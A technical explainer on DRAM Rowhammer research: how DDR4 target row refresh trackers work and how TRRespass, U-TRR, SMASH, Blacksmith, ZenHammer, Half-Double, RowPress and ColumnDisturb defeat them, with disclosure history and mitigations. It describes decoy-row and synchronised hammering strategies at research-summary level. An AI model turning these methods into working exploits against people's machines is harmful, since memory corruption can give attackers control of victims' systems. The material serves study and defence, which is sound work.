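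The effect on speed is unclear. Antipov says the mode may reduce performance, but he relies on a report in the German magazine *PC Games Hardware*, which published no measurements of its own. He also cautions against applying the 8.4% figure to the mode, since AMD's method differs from tripled refresh. The ASUS guide reports slightly higher bandwidth in synthetic tests with Relaxed and generally better results in games with Normal, which it recommends for gaming computers. It calls the differences marginal but gives no figures. Antipov notes that switching back to Normal can fix the instability but also turns off the added protection against Rowhammer.

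## Target row refresh in DDR4 and the fuzzing attacks that defeated it

Faster refresh has a high overhead because it treats every row as a possible victim. Target row refresh (TRR) has less overhead because circuits inside the DRAM chip look for rows that receive unusually many activations and refresh only the rows near them. TRR became the main Rowhammer defence in DDR4, and for a few years it appeared to work, since the standard single-sided and double-sided patterns no longer flipped bits in new modules. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers defeated it in modules from all three major manufacturers, mainly by using fuzzers, programs that try many random inputs (here, patterns of memory accesses) and keep the ones that cause a failure.

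### How the chip selects and protects rows

TRR does its preventive refreshes during ordinary refresh commands, in the same period of about 350 nanoseconds in which the chip refreshes the rows that are due. Manufacturers could therefore add TRR without a new command or any change to the processor.

The process has four steps:

1. Between refresh commands, the chip monitors activations. Some designs count the activations of individual rows, and others sample activations at particular moments or by chance.
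2. A tracker stores the row numbers of a few suspected aggressors.
3. At some or all refresh commands, the chip picks a suspect and refreshes one or more rows near it.
4. The chip then resets the suspect's count, drops the suspect from the tracker or keeps it there until another row takes its place.

The chip has little storage for tracking rows and little time for refreshing them. The trackers whose size researchers could determine hold between one and 16 rows. Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues calculate in *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) that a program can activate rows in one bank up to 149 times between two refresh commands, so it can easily activate more rows than the tracker can hold. Many designs also sample at predictable moments, for example just after a refresh command. The chip also makes few preventive refreshes. Some designs protect a single row at each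 refresh command, while others protect up to four rows but act only at every second command, or as rarely as every seventeenth.

An attacker can exploit these limits with decoy rows, which serve only to occupy or mislead the tracker. Many-sided hammering, another method, uses three or more aggressor rows in the same bank. The two methods overlap, since some aggressors may act as decoys for the others.

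### A four-entry tracker against ten aggressors

Suppose that a chip's tracker has four entries and records the first four different rows that a program activates after each refresh command. At the next command, the chip refreshes the rows on both sides of one of those four. A row's bits flip after each of its neighbours has been activated 10,000 times.

In double-sided hammering, the attacker alternates between activating rows 1 and 3, and the tracker records both. Row 2 is next to both, so the chip refreshes it at every refresh command, whichever of the two aggressors it selects. Each aggressor receives about 75 activations between refresh commands, less than 1% of the number needed for a bit flip.

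Now the attacker hammers the ten odd-numbered rows from 1 to 19. It activates them repeatedly in ascending order, restarting from row 1 after each refresh command. The tracker always holds rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the chip preventively refreshes only rows 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Rows 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 each lie between two aggressors that the tracker never records. Each aggressor receives about 15 activations per refresh interval and reaches 10,000 after about 670 intervals, or 5.2 milliseconds. Ordinary refresh reaches each row only once every 64 milliseconds, which is usually too late.

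The fixed order matters as much as the number of rows. If the chip instead picked one of the ten aggressors at random at each command, it would refresh row 10 one time in five, because two of the ten lie beside it. The chance that row 10 would go without a refresh for 670 commands in succession is about 1 in 10<sup>65</sup>. If the chip acted only at every ninth command, as some real chips do, it would have to miss row 10 only about 74 times, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 15 million. A small tracker is therefore dangerous mainly when the attacker can predict which rows it will miss, and infrequent preventive refreshes increase the danger.

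### "Rowhammer-free" memory and secret designs

DRAM manufacturers advertised DDR4 as free of Rowhammer. As examples, Frigo and colleagues cite a 2014 Samsung presentation to investors and a 2016 Micron data sheet. Some early DDR4 chips had TRR switched off by default, according to the researchers' industry contacts. The team estimates that TRR became widespread around 2016, the date of the oldest module in its collection that was rated to withstand unlimited activations.

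None of the manufacturers published how their TRR circuits worked, so computer makers and cloud providers had to rely on the manufacturers' claims. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supplied over 95% of the market. Most consumer machines had no other defence. Some Intel server processors had a related mechanism in the memory controller, called pseudo-TRR, but Frigo and colleagues found no sign of it in the consumer processors they tested.

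In the study, 11 of the 40 modules that carried the "unlimited" claim eventually had bit flips, as did both modules listed as "untested".

### TRRespass and many-sided hammering

Frigo and colleagues first studied individual modules on an FPGA test board. They hammered in ten rounds and varied the number of refresh commands after each round. In one module, double-sided hammering flipped 2,866 bits without refresh, one bit with a single refresh command per round, and none with two or more. The chip therefore must have been performing a preventive refresh at every refresh command.

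The researchers then added aggressors. With enough of them, extra refresh commands reduced the number of flips up to the fourth command in each round, after which the number stayed level. This suggested that the tracker held four rows and that the chip never protected the neighbours of the rest. Five aggressors were indeed enough to flip bits at the normal refresh rate. Larger numbers caused far fewer flips, so the tracker must have selected rows by some further rule, which the team could not work out.

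The name "target row refresh" covers quite different mechanisms. A module from another manufacturer withstood up to six aggressors but not seven. Its tracker seemed to record only the first few activations after each refresh command. Some decoy rows also worked better than others, depending on their row numbers. The researchers suspect that the chip saves storage by making certain rows compete for the same entry. A third module, from the same manufacturer as the four-entry one, refreshed several victims per command instead of one.

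Patterns that worked on the test board were much less effective on an ordinary desktop computer. A processor's memory controller reorders requests to save time, so a program cannot easily place a particular activation just after a refresh command. Analysing every chip this way and then adapting the results to a real processor would have taken too long.

The team therefore wrote a fuzzer, TRRespass, which requires no knowledge of the tracker. It picks a random number of aggressors at random positions, activates them in rotation and checks the surrounding rows for flips. A refresh window allows about 1.4 million activations, so if each aggressor needs 50,000, a pattern can include at most 28.

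TRRespass ran for more than six hours on each module and flipped bits in 13 of the 42. Frigo and colleagues identify the manufacturers only by letters:

| Manufacturer | Modules with flips | Aggressors in the most effective patterns | Flips found in 256 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 16 | 9 to 19 | 7,956 to 32,723 |
| B | 4 of 12 | 3 | 5 to 22 |
| C | 2 of 14 | 9 or 10 | 694 and 190,037 |

A simplified version of the fuzzer, which hammered randomly chosen rows in the same bank, also flipped bits in 5 of 13 mobile phones. On three of the DDR4 modules, TRRespass found patterns that flipped bits even at double the refresh rate.

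In the most vulnerable module, the researchers needed 2.3 seconds to find a flip that suited a known attack on page tables. They could not reproduce any of three known attacks on the two manufacturer B modules they tried. TRR made those modules much harder to exploit, though it didn't prevent every flip. The absence of flips in 29 modules was weaker evidence of protection, because the search had covered only a small part of each module and only one type of pattern. Frigo and colleagues warned that better search strategies might find flips in those modules too.

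### Hidden refreshes revealed by leaking cells

Rowhammer bit flips show where TRR fails but reveal little about what it does when it succeeds. Hassan and colleagues developed U-TRR, a method that detects individual preventive refreshes by using the ordinary charge leakage that makes refresh necessary.

Suppose a row always keeps its data for 150 milliseconds without a refresh but shows errors after 200. The researchers write data to this row, stop all refresh and wait 100 milliseconds. They hammer a row beside it, too few times to cause Rowhammer flips, and send one refresh command. They read the row 200 milliseconds after the write. If it contains errors, it was not refreshed during that time. If it is intact, the chip must have refreshed it at the halfway point.

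An ordinary refresh at that command could also have kept a row intact. Ordinary refreshes reach each row at a fixed interval of commands, whatever the program does, so the researchers could identify and exclude them.

The method works only with rows whose cells fail on a reliable schedule. Some cells switch unpredictably between keeping their charge for a long time and a short time, so Hassan and colleagues tested each candidate row 1,000 times before using it. They also looked for groups of nearby rows that failed after the same delay, so that they could see in a single experiment how many neighbours the chip refreshed at once.

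Researchers applied U-TRR to 45 DDR4 modules made between 2016 and 2020 by the three major manufacturers. They identified the manufacturers only by letter, as in the TRRespass study, but their vendor A may not be that study's manufacturer A.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the chip finds suspects | Counts activations | Samples activations by chance | Samples from the first activations after a preventive refresh |
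| Rows in the tracker | 16 per bank | 1, usually shared by all banks | Unknown |
| Refresh commands with a preventive refresh | Every 9th | Every 2nd, 4th or 9th | Every 8th, 9th or 17th |
| Rows refreshed each time | 4, or 2 in a later version | 2, or 4 in one version | 2, or 1 where rows form isolated pairs |
| Modules tested | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rows with flips under tailored patterns | 73% to 99% | 23% to 99.9% | 1% to 99.9% |

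Vendor A's tracker is a table of 16 rows with a count for each. At every ninth refresh command, the chip refreshes the neighbours of one row in the table. It alternates between the row with the highest count and the next row in a fixed rotation, so the neighbours of a row with a low count are eventually refreshed too. When the table is full, a new row replaces the one with the lowest count. An attacker can hammer two aggressors early in a refresh interval and then hammer 16 decoys for the rest of it, which pushes the aggressors out of the table before the chip refreshes their neighbours.

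These modules also refresh all their rows more often than the standard requires, though this did not stop the tailored attack. Ordinary refresh reaches each row once every 3,758 refresh commands instead of about 8,192, which shortens the refresh window from 64 milliseconds to 29. Hassan and colleagues suspect that the vendor did this either as further protection against Rowhammer or because smaller cells lose their charge sooner.

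Vendor B's chips track a single row. They sample activations with some probability, and each new sample replaces the last. A row activated 2,000 times in succession was practically certain to be sampled. An attacker can therefore hammer the aggressors first and the decoys afterwards, so that the one entry most likely holds a decoy when the preventive refresh comes. In two of the three versions, all the banks share this entry. Since banks work in parallel, an attacker can fit more decoy activations into the same time by activating decoys in several other banks at once.

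In vendor C's chips, an attacker has to activate the decoys before the aggressors. Most of these chips select only from the first 2,000 activations in each bank after a preventive refresh, and they are more likely to select earlier ones. In the version that performs a preventive refresh at every seventeenth refresh command, about 2,500 activations fit between two preventive refreshes. The attacker can use the first 2,000 on decoys and the remaining 500 or so to hammer the aggressors, because the chip ignores those later activations.

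Standard hammering flipped no bits in any of the 45 modules, but patterns tailored to each design flipped bits in all of them. In 21 modules, more than 99.9% of the rows in the tested bank had at least one flip. The lowest share, 1%, came from a vendor C module whose cells withstood far more activations than most. In three vendor C modules made in late 2020, 6,000 to 7,000 activations of each neighbour were enough to flip a bit, well below the 10,000 that Kim, Patel and colleagues had found in their weakest DDR4 chip.

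The flips were also too dense for common error correction. Some 64-bit words contained up to seven flips, far more than SECDED can handle. Chipkill, a stronger code that repairs all the errors from one failed chip, offers no guarantee when flips occur in several chips.

However, Hassan and colleagues sent all these commands from an FPGA board. The experiments show that the TRR designs have exploitable gaps, but an ordinary program would still have to produce the same timing through a processor's caches and memory controller.

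### Keeping in step with refresh from a browser

The toy example shows why the attack needs precise timing. The attacker starts again from row 1 after every refresh command. If it kept rotating through the ten rows instead, 149 activations would end one short of a full round, and the next interval would begin with a different row. Over ten intervals, every aggressor would at some point be among the first four rows activated, and the chip would protect all the victims at least occasionally.

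A program can detect refresh commands indirectly by timing its own memory requests, because a request that arrives during a refresh has to wait. These delays occur about every 7.8 microseconds. Once the program has detected them, it can start its accesses at the same point in each refresh interval.

de Ridder, Frigo and colleagues (2021), in *SMASH*, managed this from JavaScript, the language of scripts on web pages. Like the 2016 attack on machines with doubled refresh, SMASH gets past the cache through the order of its accesses. It also mixes requests that the cache can answer with requests that reach the DRAM. The mixture controls the pace of hammering and keeps it in step with refresh. The attack took control of the Firefox browser in 15 minutes on average, without using any software bug.

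SMASH depended on an operating-system feature called transparent huge pages, according to the project page of VUSec, the research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The feature gives programs memory in large contiguous blocks, which makes it easier to find addresses that compete for the same place in the cache. Turning it off would hinder this version of the attack.

Synchronisation made many-sided hammering more practical without making more modules vulnerable. Another team that tried the SMASH patterns on its own modules found more working patterns on some of them but defeated TRR on no additional ones. In later work on browser attacks, *Posthammer* (de Ridder, Jattke and Razavi, 2025) exploited postponed refresh commands, which delay the chip's next chance to protect a victim row.

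### Blacksmith and uneven hammering

All these many-sided attacks activated each aggressor about the same number of times. That helps the attacker disturb victims as fast as possible, but it also makes the aggressors the most active rows in the bank, which are the rows TRR tries to detect. *BLACKSMITH* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) instead used patterns that activated some aggressors more often than others.

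As Rowhammer thresholds fell, attackers needed fewer activations for the aggressor rows and could use more on decoys. At a threshold of 10,000 activations per aggressor, double-sided hammering of one victim uses less than 2% of the activation budget, leaving the rest for decoys. The two aggressors together need to average only about 2.4 activations per refresh interval. Hammering the most vulnerable DDR3 module of 2014 would have taken about a tenth of the same budget.

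This freedom creates a new difficulty for the attacker, because there are far too many uneven patterns to try. Jattke and colleagues calculated that the number of ways to distribute 10,000 activations over a refresh window has more than 23,000 digits. They began with a simple test on 40 recently bought DDR4 modules, running each kind of pattern for six hours:

| Pattern | Modules with flips |
|---|---|
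| Ordinary many-sided hammering | 14 of 40 |
| Many-sided hammering with a further pair of aggressors at random times | 11 of 40 |
| Fully random accesses with a pair of aggressors at random times | 15 of 40 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 40 |

Randomising the pattern caused bit flips in some modules where ordinary many-sided hammering had failed, but half of the modules tested still had no flips. Further experiments showed that success depended on the order in which a pattern activates its aggressor rows, how regularly it returns to them and how intensely it hammers them each time.

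The team built these properties into a fuzzer called Blacksmith. It gives each group of aggressors a random frequency, phase and amplitude, terms borrowed from signal processing. The frequency determines how often the group appears in the pattern, the phase when it first appears, and the amplitude how many times in succession the program hammers it. One pair might appear in short bursts throughout the pattern while another appears rarely but for longer. The resulting patterns are irregular enough to evade many trackers, but they still repeat, so the disturbance can accumulate in the same victims.

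Blacksmith flipped bits in all 40 modules, 2.6 times as many modules as the earlier many-sided patterns, and caused 87 times as many flips on average. It also flipped bits in 16 of 19 devices with low-power LPDDR4X memory. The researchers then worked out the TRR design of one device that had withstood Blacksmith and found that it could flip bits in that device with different settings.

### From Intel to AMD

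When Jattke and colleagues began *ZenHammer*, no one had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on AMD's Zen processors. AMD machines used the same DRAM modules as Intel machines, so TRR protected them no better. Jattke and colleagues attribute the lack of attacks to three obstacles in the processor.

An attacker must know which addresses lie in the same bank and in neighbouring rows. Each processor translates addresses by its own formula, and AMD's was undocumented, so the team worked it out from measurements. The hammering also had to stay in step with refresh commands and activate rows fast enough to reach the threshold in time. The methods used on Intel processors were too slow on AMD's.

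After solving these problems, Jattke and colleagues flipped bits in seven of ten DDR4 modules on a Zen 2 processor and in six of the ten on Zen 3. At least one module therefore had flips on only one of the processors, although its TRR circuit was the same in both tests. A result of "no flips" may depend on the processor and the attack program as much as on the memory. In one comparison, the Zen 3 system produced up to 46 times as many flips as an Intel Coffee Lake system, according to the researchers' slides. The attack also flipped bits in one DDR5 module.

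### Why random search worked against secret designs

Manufacturers kept the tracker's design secret, but a fuzzer doesn't need to know the design because it only checks whether a pattern flips bits. Vendor B's chips fail when decoys follow the aggressors, and vendor C's fail when decoys come first. Someone designing an attack by hand would have to know which chip is in the machine, but a program that randomises the order will eventually try both.

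The search was practical despite the large number of possible patterns because a single module could have many that worked. TRRespass found at least two for every module in which it caused bit flips, including 488 for one module and 523 for another. A small tracker misses many rows under many different patterns, so an attacker does not have to find the best one.

A fuzzer can also run for hours on a test machine, and a pattern that works can usually cause the same flip again. Frigo and colleagues repeated flips on one module from each manufacturer, although some took several attempts. A tracker that made truly unpredictable choices would make working patterns harder to find and their flips harder to repeat. Hassan and colleagues suspect that even vendor B's sampling is only pseudo-random, meaning that it follows a fixed procedure, but they did not investigate further.

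Fuzzing cannot show that a module is safe. TRRespass flipped no bits in 29 of 42 modules, but a year later Hassan and colleagues used detailed knowledge of the designs to flip bits in all 45 modules they tested. Keeping the designs secret hurt defenders more than attackers, because buyers had no published design to analyse and no test that could confirm the "Rowhammer-free" claim.

Jattke and colleagues conclude in *BLACKSMITH* that the situation was perhaps worse than when Rowhammer was discovered. This is plausible if judged by the share of vulnerable modules, since bits flipped in all 40 of their DDR4 modules and in 110 of the 129 DDR3 modules tested in 2014. But the DDR3 modules failed under the simplest patterns, while attacks on DDR4 require searching for a pattern that works on each type of module, and often close synchronisation with refresh. TRR made attacks considerably harder and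 probably reduced accidental flips in normal use, but it did not guarantee protection against an attacker willing to search for a working pattern.

### The industry's response

Frigo and colleagues told the affected companies about the vulnerability, CVE-2020-10255, in November 2019 and published their findings in March 2020. They reported that the disclosure had started an industry-wide effort to address the problem, but they expected effective measures to take time.

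Blacksmith became public on 15 November 2021, after Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre passed the findings to manufacturers and cloud providers. Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Oracle and Google confirmed receiving them. SK Hynix discussed the LPDDR4X results with the researchers, and Intel discussed a possible countermeasure. None of the companies told the researchers what it planned to do.

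In its notice on *ZenHammer*, AMD describes Rowhammer as an industry-wide DRAM issue and points out that the researchers did not regard the attacks as a new kind of problem. That is a fair account of where the fault lies, but owners of existing modules still depend on measures outside the memory, such as the faster refresh and error correction that AMD recommended.

TRR is part of the chip, so software companies could do little about it. Red Hat, in its notice on Blacksmith (*CVE-2021-42114*), calls the flaw a hardware issue that ordinary software updates cannot fix. MITRE, in the official vulnerability record of the same name, suggests error-correcting memory as a workaround, which makes attacks substantially harder without preventing them completely. In 2025, *ECC.fail*, by Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with such memory. Manufacturers meanwhile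 kept TRR in DDR5 and in the GDDR6 memory of graphics cards, but with different trackers that attackers had to study afresh.

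## Disturbance that escapes adjacent-row refresh and activation counts

Attacks such as TRRespass and Blacksmith work because a small tracker misses some of the aggressor rows. A perfect tracker would stop them, but it would fully protect the memory only if aggressors disturbed no rows beyond their immediate neighbours and the number of activations alone determined the damage. Most defences rely on both assumptions. Half-Double, an attack published in 2022, disproved the first, and RowPress disproved the second a year later. In 2025, researchers reported ColumnDisturb, which can affect thousands of rows at once.

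### Half-Double

Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, in *Half-Double* (2022), flipped bits in a victim row by hammering rows two positions away from it. Their attack uses the chip's own defence. Suppose that row 3 is the victim:

1. The attacker alternates between activating rows 1 and 5. Each is two positions from the victim and disturbs it very slightly.
2. The tracker correctly identifies rows 1 and 5 as aggressors.
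3. The chip refreshes their neighbours, rows 0, 2, 4 and 6. It does not refresh row 3, which is beside neither aggressor.
4. To refresh a row, the chip has to open it. Each preventive refresh of row 2 or 4 is therefore an activation directly beside the victim.
5. The many weak disturbances from rows 1 and 5 combine with the few strong ones from rows 2 and 4 until bits flip in row 3.

The attacker never has to access rows 2 and 4, because target row refresh (TRR) activates them. Detecting the aggressors more reliably does not help, since it only leads to more refreshes of those two rows.

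To measure the two contributions separately, the researchers turned refresh off on an FPGA test board and imitated TRR by activating the adjacent rows now and then. They tested 32 victim rows in a DDR4 module:

| Rows activated | Total activations | Time | Victim rows with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent rows only | 18,000 | 1.2 ms | 1 |
| Adjacent rows only | 36,000 | 2.4 ms | 32 |
| Rows two away only | 4,000,000 | 270 ms | 1 |
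| Rows two away, with 256 activations of adjacent rows | 950,272 | 64 ms | 32 |
| Rows two away, with 32 activations of adjacent rows | 950,272 | 64 ms | 29 |

Neither set of activations could have flipped these bits alone. The 256 activations of adjacent rows are less than 2% of the smallest number that flipped a bit in ordinary hammering. The 950,016 activations of the more distant rows are about a quarter of the number needed for a single flip.

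A control experiment on a device with LPDDR4X memory supported this conclusion. The researchers still activated the adjacent rows, but activated unrelated rows instead of the ones two away. As they activated the adjacent rows less often, the bit flips stopped sooner than in the real attack.

Kogler and colleagues suggest that the adjacent row passes the disturbance on to the victim, but they do not explain how this happens in the silicon. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* leaves such variants to later device studies.

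### Devices affected by Half-Double

The team tested three DDR4 modules on the board and ten ordinary devices. Half-Double flipped bits in two of the modules, although one needed a refresh window of 128 milliseconds instead of 64. It also flipped bits in five devices with LPDDR4X memory: two Chromebooks of the same model and the Pixel 3, OnePlus 5T and HTC U11 phones. In the same test, one Chromebook had 2,614 flips and the other had 67.

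Kogler and colleagues saw no flips on two Samsung phones and three PCs with Intel processors. These devices may still be vulnerable, because the team could have hammered the wrong rows without knowing how they were arranged. They write that the effect also exists in PCs with DDR4 memory, but none of the three PCs in their results showed it.

Many-sided hammering with up to 20 aggressors flipped no bits on the more vulnerable Chromebook. Half-Double flipped 956 bits in the time a 12-aggressor pattern flipped none. Using an ordinary program, the team gained control of the Chromebook's entire memory in less than 45 minutes on average. On-die ECC corrected single flips, so the attack needed two in the same protected word. Finding a useful flip took about 23 minutes, and the researchers estimate it would take 4 to 6.4 hours on three other devices.

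### The cost of refreshing more rows

Kogler and colleagues propose refreshing the rows up to two positions from each aggressor. This doubles the preventive refreshes per aggressor from two to four. A DRAM chip has little time for them, although some of the TRR designs Hassan and colleagues analysed already refreshed four rows at a time.

The outer rows need refreshing less often. In the module described above, Half-Double flipped a bit after about 297,000 activations, compared with 18,000 for double-sided hammering. If the defence refreshed the outer rows one-sixteenth as often as the inner ones, it would make only about 6% more preventive refreshes. That ratio is a rough guide, because the researchers did not try fewer than 297,000 activations and tested only 32 rows. Refreshing the outer rows also activates them, which slightly disturbs rows further away.

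A tracker can also count each preventive refresh as an activation of the refreshed row. This guards against a defence refreshing a row so often that the refreshes themselves hammer its neighbours. A chip that refreshed the same row at every DDR5 refresh command would activate it 8,192 times in one refresh window, which is within the range of thresholds cited for DDR5. If the tracker acted after every 2,000 activations, it would trigger four extra rounds of preventive refreshes per window.

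The extra work is small, but a tracker with only a few entries would fill up faster. Chips with a counter in every row would avoid that problem. Counting refreshes alone would not stop Half-Double, because the attack needs far fewer than 2,000 activations of the adjacent rows, so the defence must also protect the rows two positions from the aggressor.

Half-Double threatens any defence that refreshes only adjacent rows, including those in the memory controller. Kogler and colleagues warn that pseudo-TRR in some Intel server processors could also supply the activations the attack needs. They suggest swapping a heavily activated row with another in the same bank, so that an attacker cannot keep hammering near the same victim.

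### RowPress

An ordinary Rowhammer program closes each row as soon as possible to fit in more activations. Luo, Olgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *RowPress* that keeping an aggressor row open longer can greatly reduce the number of activations needed to flip bits. Opening and closing the row causes some of the disturbance, but charge also leaks in neighbouring cells for as long as the row stays open. The shortest activation in their tests lasted 36 nanoseconds, so one lasting 7.8 microseconds gives this leakage over 200 times as long to act.

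Memory controllers often keep a row open in case a program needs more data from it. In DDR4, a row can stay open for up to 7.8 microseconds before the controller must close it for the next refresh command. If the controller postpones eight refresh commands, the limit rises to 70.2 microseconds.

The researchers tested 164 DDR4 chips on 21 modules from the three major manufacturers, with refresh turned off. The table shows the reduction in the number of activations needed, compared with single-sided hammering at 36 nanoseconds:

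| Time open per activation | At 50°C | At 80°C |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 µs | 21-fold on average, up to 59-fold | 48-fold on average, up to 122-fold |
| 70.2 µs | 190-fold on average, up to 537-fold | 438-fold on average, up to 1,106-fold |
| 30 ms | One activation enough in 13.1% of rows with flips | One activation enough in 82.8% of rows with flips |

RowPress has a smaller advantage over double-sided Rowhammer. At 80°C, the best RowPress pattern reduced the total number of activations needed to cause a bit flip by an average factor of 17.6 when rows were held open for 7.8 microseconds and 159.4 when they were held open for 70.2 microseconds.

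At 50°C, a single opening of 9 to 10 milliseconds flipped a bit in the most vulnerable rows. One type of SK Hynix chip needed only 3 milliseconds at 80°C. Openings this long are possible only on a test board, because an ordinary controller has to close the row much sooner to send refresh commands.

RowPress needs fewer activations than Rowhammer, but not less time. In Samsung chips at 50°C, the average row flipped a bit after one opening of 43.3 milliseconds or 10,000 openings of 4.3 microseconds, both about 43 milliseconds in total. Double-sided Rowhammer can reach a threshold of 10,000 activations in less than one millisecond. RowPress is dangerous because an attacker can use it to flip bits before an activation counter reaches its limit.

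Doubling DDR4's refresh rate, which shortens the refresh window to 32 milliseconds, would protect the average row at 50°C but not the weakest ones. At 80°C, the average time needed to flip a bit falls to between 17 and 27 milliseconds, depending on the manufacturer, so even the average row would be vulnerable.

### How RowPress flips differ

RowPress and Rowhammer flip almost entirely different cells. When a row stayed open for 7.8 microseconds or more, fewer than 0.013% of the cells vulnerable to RowPress also flipped under Rowhammer, and fewer than 0.34% also lost their data through ordinary leakage. A Rowhammer test of a module would therefore miss nearly all the cells that RowPress can flip.

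The usual direction of the flips changed too. With the researchers' checkerboard pattern of alternating bits, most Rowhammer flips were from 0 to 1. When rows stayed open longer, all flips in nearly all types of Samsung and SK Hynix chip were from 1 to 0. One type of Micron chip showed the opposite trend. Luo and colleagues thought this might be because some cells represent a 1 as an empty capacitor.

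Hammering from both sides also loses its advantage when rows stay open longer. At 80°C and open times above 7.8 microseconds, one aggressor row needed fewer activations than two in almost all types of chip. Newer chips tended to be more vulnerable. Among three generations of Samsung chips with the same capacity, the share of tested rows with RowPress flips rose from less than 60% in the oldest to nearly 100% in the newest.

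### RowPress on a computer with TRR

Luo and colleagues tested RowPress on an ordinary computer with an Intel Core i5-10400 processor and a Samsung DDR4 module with TRR. A program cannot set how long the memory controller keeps a row open, but it can request several pieces of data from that row, and the controller then keeps the row open to serve the requests. Their test program also used decoy rows to bypass TRR, as earlier attacks had done.

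The team tested 1,500 victim rows at four rates of hammering. Ordinary Rowhammer flipped bits only at the highest rate, where it flipped eight. RowPress flipped none at the lowest rate, up to 83 at one middle rate and 436 at the other, and up to 258 at the highest. Keeping the aggressor rows open even longer reduced the number of flips, probably because the pattern no longer fitted between refresh commands and activated the aggressors too rarely.

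The longer open time may explain only part of the difference. Reading more data from each aggressor also made aggressor activations rarer relative to decoy activations, which the researchers believe helped the aggressors escape TRR. The experiment shows that an ordinary program can use RowPress to flip bits despite TRR, but the team did not develop it into an attack that takes over a computer.

RowPress threatens any defence that sets its activation limit only from Rowhammer tests, even if its tracker records every activation. *ImPress* (2024) therefore warns that RowPress can break defences that would otherwise be secure at their intended threshold.

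### Limiting or counting open time

The memory controller can limit the disturbance by closing every row after a maximum time. Luo and colleagues also lower the activation limit, because even a slightly longer opening causes more disturbance. When they extended the open time from 36 to 186 nanoseconds, the number of activations needed for double-sided hammering fell by a factor of 1.56 to 1.64 on average. With a cap of 186 nanoseconds, a defence designed for a threshold of 4,000 activations should therefore use about 2,400. PARA would have to act on one activation in 120 instead of one in 200, and Graphene would need about 520 table entries per bank instead of 312. A real design should use the weakest chip's ratio instead of an average.

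With both changes, PARA slowed programs by another 3.6% on average and 13.1% at worst. With Graphene, performance improved by 0.63% on average but fell by 4.6% at worst. Performance can improve because closing a row early saves time if the next request is for another row. The cap slows programs that read long stretches of adjacent data, since the controller must keep reopening the same row. According to *ImPress*, low caps had little effect on the SPEC benchmarks, a common set of test programs, but could significantly slow the Stream benchmarks, which read memory this way.

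The other remedy is to let rows stay open and convert the time into equivalent activations. Suppose that a defence refreshes a row's neighbours after 2,000 activations, and an attacker opens the row for 7.8 microseconds at a time. There are several ways to set the conversion:

| Basis of the conversion | Activations counted per opening | Openings before a preventive refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Count every opening as one | 1 | 2,000 |
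| Average chip at 50°C | 21 | 96 |
| Worst type of chip at 80°C | 122 | 17 |
| One activation per 50 ns | 156 | 13 |

The last method divides the open time by the row cycle time. The result is higher than the measured ratio in every case in the earlier table. At 70.2 microseconds, for example, it counts 1,404 activations, while the largest measured reduction was 1,106-fold. But for an average chip at 50°C, it counts over seven times as much disturbance as necessary, so ordinary programs that keep rows open would trigger many extra preventive refreshes. The tracker must also measure how long each row stays open. Per-row counters need a similar adjustment if they count only activations.

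### Revised explanations of the physics

*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* compared earlier computer models of DRAM cells with tests on real DDR4 modules and found several discrepancies.

Of the two wordlines beside a victim cell, one controls a cell in the same strip of silicon as the victim, and the other is called the passing wordline. A leading model predicted that double-sided hammering would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but real chips have flips in both directions. In new simulations, a charge trap near the first wordline favoured flips from 1 to 0, and one near the passing wordline favoured flips from 0 to 1. If this explanation is right, few cells should flip both ways. In the tests, only 1.5% to 6.8% of the affected positions did so on average.

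The wordlines' positions may also explain why flips from 0 to 1 appear first. The passing wordline is closer to the victim's capacitor contact, so electrons travel a shorter distance. At high activation counts, flips from 1 to 0 become more numerous, perhaps because manufacturing leaves more traps near the other wordline. No one has confirmed this by measuring the traps directly.

The models had also predicted that RowPress would flip bits from 0 to 1 when the wordline of the cell sharing the victim's silicon stayed open, but the researchers found no such flips. In measurements on manufactured transistors, the leakage was too weak to fill the victim's capacitor until the wordline reached about 4 volts, well above the 2.5 volts the simulations assumed for normal operation. The study accounted for which cells store a 1 as an empty capacitor, so such cells are a plausible explanation for the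 unusual Micron chips in the 2023 tests.

A RowPress test that leaves all the victim capacitors empty may produce no bit flips, however long the aggressor row stays open. A test designed for Rowhammer could therefore make a chip look safe from RowPress and lead a designer to set the defence's limit too high.

*A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of disturbance that many simulations omit. Before a row opens, the bitlines are at about half the full voltage. The sense amplifiers then drive them to nearly zero or full voltage and hold them there until the row closes. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* kept the bitline at half voltage in its simulations for simplicity. Bai and colleagues measured about a ninefold increase in leakage from a charged cell when they lowered the bitline from half voltage to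 zero, even though the cell's transistor was off.

Their framework combines three mechanisms. Electrons moving through traps affect only cells in the same small area of silicon. Coupling between wordlines reaches further but weakens with distance. Leakage caused by bitline voltage can affect any cell on the same bitline. In their simulations, the first mechanism dominates Rowhammer, while RowPress begins the same way but continues mainly through steady leakage.

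Bai and colleagues also offer a different reason why flips from 1 to 0 eventually outnumber flips from 0 to 1. Further disturbance has less effect on an empty capacitor as it fills, while a full one keeps draining at nearly the same rate. Both this explanation and the one based on manufacturing could be true. Their model matches the average leakage of about 700,000 transistors, but the model cannot yet predict a chip's Rowhammer threshold because the first flips come from rare cells.

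### ColumnDisturb

The third mechanism helps explain ColumnDisturb, which Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated on 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips. A bank contains blocks of rows called subarrays. Each bitline runs through all the rows of one subarray, and half of a subarray's bitlines share sense amplifiers with each neighbouring subarray. Opening one row therefore changes the voltage on bitlines in three subarrays, which together contained up to 3,072 rows in the chips tested.

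In ColumnDisturb, repeatedly opening a row, or keeping it open, can flip bits in distant rows that share its bitlines. In tests by Bai and colleagues, with refresh off for four seconds at 85°C, Rowhammer and RowPress flips were concentrated near the aggressor row. ColumnDisturb flips, all from 1 to 0, were spread throughout each subarray, and their number changed abruptly at its boundaries.

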